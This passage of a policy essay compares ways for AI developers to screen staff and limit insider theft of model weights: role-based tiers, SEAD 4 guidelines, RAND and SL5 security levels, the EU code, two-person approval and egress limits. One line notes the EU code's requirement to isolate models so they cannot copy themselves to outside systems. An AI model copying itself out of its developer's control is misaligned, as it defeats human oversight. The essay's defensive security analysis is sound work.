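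This is legally risky as well as unfair. Title VII can prohibit a neutral test that excludes people of one national origin much more often than others, unless the employer shows that the test is job-related and necessary. That would be easier to show for a test that flags an undisclosed salary than for one that flags a weekly call to a parent.

US developers can change the test, because section 126.18 binds foreign recipients of arms technology, not American AI companies. They could drop the presumption and separate ties that involve duties or money from ties that are merely personal. An engineer with a second salary or a contract with a state laboratory would have to resolve it before the company granted access. An engineer with parents in Chengdu would stay on the project, and the company would talk with her privately about what to do if officials ever approached her parents. The company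 should also compare how often people of different origins fail the review. If nearly all the people who fail are Chinese-born, it should find out which question is responsible.

### Borrowing the government's guidelines

For the top tier, Just Security suggests adapting Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the guidelines that federal agencies use to decide who can hold a security clearance. The directive has 13 headings, from debt and criminal conduct to outside activities and misuse of computers. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can resolve it. For instance, foreign relatives may raise a concern, while deep and long-standing ties to the United States can help resolve it. The official deciding the case is supposed to consider the person as a whole instead of adding up a score.

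This is a clear improvement on counting contacts because it depends on what a tie means. Financial vulnerability, one of the three factors singled out in the proposal, also applies to people of any origin. Another factor, "foreign preference", makes much less sense at a private company. The government gives clearances almost exclusively to US citizens, and it can reasonably ask whether a citizen has acted as though they preferred another country. But a company may employ a French researcher on a work visa, who votes in French elections and holds a French passport because she is French.

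Agencies also resolve doubts in favour of national security. A private employer that rejected everyone it had doubts about would have no similar protection from discrimination law. Private employers would also have to leave out some of the directive's questions, such as those on psychological conditions, which disability law restricts. A developer could reasonably keep the method of weighing each concern against mitigating facts, and write its own shorter list of concerns.

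### What the three documents ask for

The tiers are a proposal in an article. Developers who want more detailed requirements can choose from three documents, which differ a good deal in how demanding they are.

RAND's 2024 work on model weights introduced five security levels as benchmarks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted them to protect methods. Level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND considered it impossible to achieve at the time.

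The non-profit SL5 Task Force is trying to make security level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the requirements that take longest to prepare. They imagine an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of level 5, and the aim is to give developers the option of activating it within three to six months.

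The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by contrast, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that this chapter may come to shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard.

| | RAND levels | Thiergart and colleagues | European Commission code |
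|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Insider-threat programme from level 3; occasional integrity tests of staff from level 4 | A detailed disclosure form for everyone; interviews with the person and referees in the top two of five tiers | Staff and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control it |
| Monitoring | Manual and automated monitoring of sensitive actions from level 3 | From periodic criminal checks and account audits to intensive monitoring in the top tier | Measures against copying weights to devices the company does not manage |
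| Two-person approval | For sensitive interactions with weights, from level 3 | For operations on weights; two people present in secure rooms | Not among the insider measures |

The European code is the least demanding. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts four requirements on insider threats in the code: background checks, training staff to recognise and report such threats, isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems, and checking training data for tampering. Only the first two concern employees. The code leaves the content of background checks to developers and national law.

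Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels and add obligations as the levels rise. Staff in the lowest two levels sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring. At the third level, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at the fourth they must also give notice of travel. Staff at the fifth level, who look after the model weights, also accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Only they may enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

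Parts of this scheme vary little with a person's access. Everyone, including people with only ordinary office access, fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form for government clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, so a receptionist goes only five months longer between screenings than someone who holds the keys to the weights. In a later working draft, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* no longer mentions the form. It calls for vetting in proportion to a person's unescorted access to the weights, which is closer to the principle that checks should match the harm a person could do. Developers can do this vetting either through a partnership with the government or through their own sensitivity levels.

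The scheme also conflicts with California law in places. Section 16600 would void a post-employment restriction that kept an engineer from joining a competitor, but not a duty to keep secrets. Thiergart and colleagues list two related open questions: how to handle monitoring in California and Illinois, and how to screen people who are not US citizens. Screening matters a great deal because the industry recruits worldwide. A US background check can go back to childhood for someone raised in Texas but only three years for someone who arrived in 2023, and a short record is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

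### Who has promised what

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the European code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the insider measures. Meta refused to sign any of it. Signing commits a company to background checks for people near unreleased weights, but the public can't see how thorough the checks are.

No developer appears to have committed to the SL5 Standard. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's head of information security, contributed to it, but Thiergart and colleagues say that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse its contents.

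Some companies have made commitments too. Google's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights, and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. At the time, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to withstand. Two-person approval still makes insider theft harder, but a company that uses it has not necessarily committed to preventing it.

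### Forty people with access to the weights

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, of whom 600 are foreign nationals. Forty people can access the weights of its best model, and 12 of them are foreign nationals. The company is considering whether to restrict all foreign nationals or closely review everyone who can access the weights.

| | Nationality rule | Role rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| People restricted or reviewed | 600 | 40 |
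| Of these, people who cannot reach the weights | 588 | 0 |
| People who can reach the weights and whom the rule ignores | 28 | 0 |

The nationality rule burdens 15 times as many people as the role rule, yet it does not cover 70% of those who could take the model. Under the role rule, 28 Americans have to answer questions that they would not face under the nationality rule. The 12 foreigners fare better under the role rule because they keep their jobs if a review finds nothing.

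Reviewing 40 people won't reliably find a thief among them, and most of the people it flags will be innocent because thieves are rare. The company can gain more by checking whether all 40 need access to the weights.

Perhaps 26 of them are researchers who run the model and study its answers. They could use an interface instead of the file itself. Another eight maintain the training software. Thiergart and colleagues would require such engineers to submit code to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs near the weights, and would not allow live programming there. The remaining six manage the storage and the keys. The developer could require two of them to approve every transfer, and split the key so that neither can use their half alone.

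To see the effect, imagine that each person has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of the others. That figure is invented and probably much too high. The chance that at least one of *n* people is willing is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

- With 40 people, any of whom can act alone, it is 33%.
- With six, it is 6%.
- If a theft needs two willing people among the six, it falls to about 0.15%, or one in 700.

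None of these reductions requires the company to know anything about anyone's private life. However, people do not act independently. A spy service that recruits one custodian may try to recruit a second, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The company also has to check whoever writes the interface or signs the code.

A limit on outgoing data slows theft if approval fails. At one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days. Even if a thief compressed the weights to a quarter of that size, the transfer would take more than six weeks. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word), enough for several hundred researchers to read answers at once.

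Some specialists RAND consulted were certain that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on outgoing data, which some considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND answered that better interfaces reduce the conflict between security and legitimate work. This seems right for people who only need a model's answers, but it is less convincing for those who study its internal workings, because they would have to wait for approval each time they changed a line of code.

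### Jensen Huang and the problem of executives

Chief executives are easy to overlook in a scheme based on access, because they seldom open technical files.

The affair is therefore not evidence that Huang gave away a secret, but it does show how little the usual checks apply to someone in his position. He is a US citizen, so a nationality rule would not have applied to him. Nobody vets a founder before hiring him, and a check in the company's early years could not have revealed a relationship that began later.

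Access tiers should reflect what someone knows and can order others to do, as well as which files they can open. A developer that set tiers by file permissions alone might place its chief executive near the bottom, even though he knows the company's plans and can tell an engineer to send him a document or ask the security team to make an exception. RAND partly addresses this at level 4, which includes vetting investors and others in "positions of influence" and a security team with the authority to resist other parts of the company. Level 5 adds active protection for executives.

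A rule on reporting foreign contacts would have covered the relationship in principle, but a chief executive would be reporting to security staff who work for him. He should report instead to an independent director who can hire outside investigators. The rule should be limited to people close to an executive who work for a customer, a rival or a foreign government, or who keep asking about the business. It should treat a sexual partner and a golf partner the same way, and the company doesn't need to know about an executive's other sexual relationships.

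Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, recommends teaching executives to recognise manipulation. The warning signs he lists include a relationship that moves unusually fast and encouragement to keep secrets. He also wants colleagues to have a way to intervene when the boss won't listen, because by then the boss "may already be emotionally invested". Technical limits are more dependable than either measure. A chief executive doesn't need to be able to copy weights or chip designs, and if two custodians must approve every transfer, that rule should apply to the chief executive's requests too.

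### Objections and replies

Employees' access changes more often than companies repeat background checks. An engineer who gradually accumulates permissions can move from the lowest access tier to the highest without a new review. A whole team can also move up without changing jobs if its model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen people whose new role needs a higher level and review every position once a year. Because a year is a long time in AI development, it would be safer to link account permissions directly to screening. An account couldn't open the model weights until the review was complete, and it would lose that permission after, say, 90 days unless a manager renewed it. When a model crossed a danger threshold, the company would have to re-examine the access list before doing anything else with the model.

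Tiers built around weights also leave out people who know valuable methods. A researcher who designed the training recipe may have no access to the finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this by grading protection of methods separately from protection of weights, so a developer could choose level 4 for one and level 2 for the other. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, so that even a planted spy should learn only one part of the work. At the strictest level, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

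The company can then put the few people who know a complete recipe in the top tier. But if 200 researchers know it, the top tier grows from 40 people to as many as 240, and grading by role spares far fewer people from review. The company would have to either review all 240 or divide up research that benefits from being shared. Reviewing them is probably less harmful as long as the review stays short, because splitting up a research group affects its work every day.

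People who fail a review may have no way to challenge it, because private employers don't have to offer the written reasons and appeal that the government gives to most people it refuses a clearance. Employers can still choose to tell the employee which tie or debt caused the concern, let her answer it, and have someone outside her team reconsider. Graded access makes a mistake less harmful, since an engineer who fails the top-tier review can work in a lower tier while she appeals. She should keep her pay and job grade. Otherwise the transfer punishes her for something nobody has proved, and the Supreme Court's "some harm" test in *Muldrow* would make it easier for her to sue.

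Grading reviews by role also saves staff time. The State Department expects the records for section 126.18 to take companies about ten hours per response, according to PolicyRisk's *State Dept's Endless Quest for Security Paperwork Feedback*, but interviews and investigations take much longer. If a full review takes 40 hours and a contacts review takes five, our developer with 2,000 staff would spend 1,600 hours on its top 40 people and 1,500 on another 300 in the middle tier. Together, that is less than two people's work for a year. Giving everyone the full review would take 80,000 hours, or about 44 people's work for a year.

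A small start-up saves much less, because nearly every engineer may belong in the top tier, as Xuechen Li probably would have at xAI. The start-up can still require two people to approve each transfer of the weights, which takes a few minutes.
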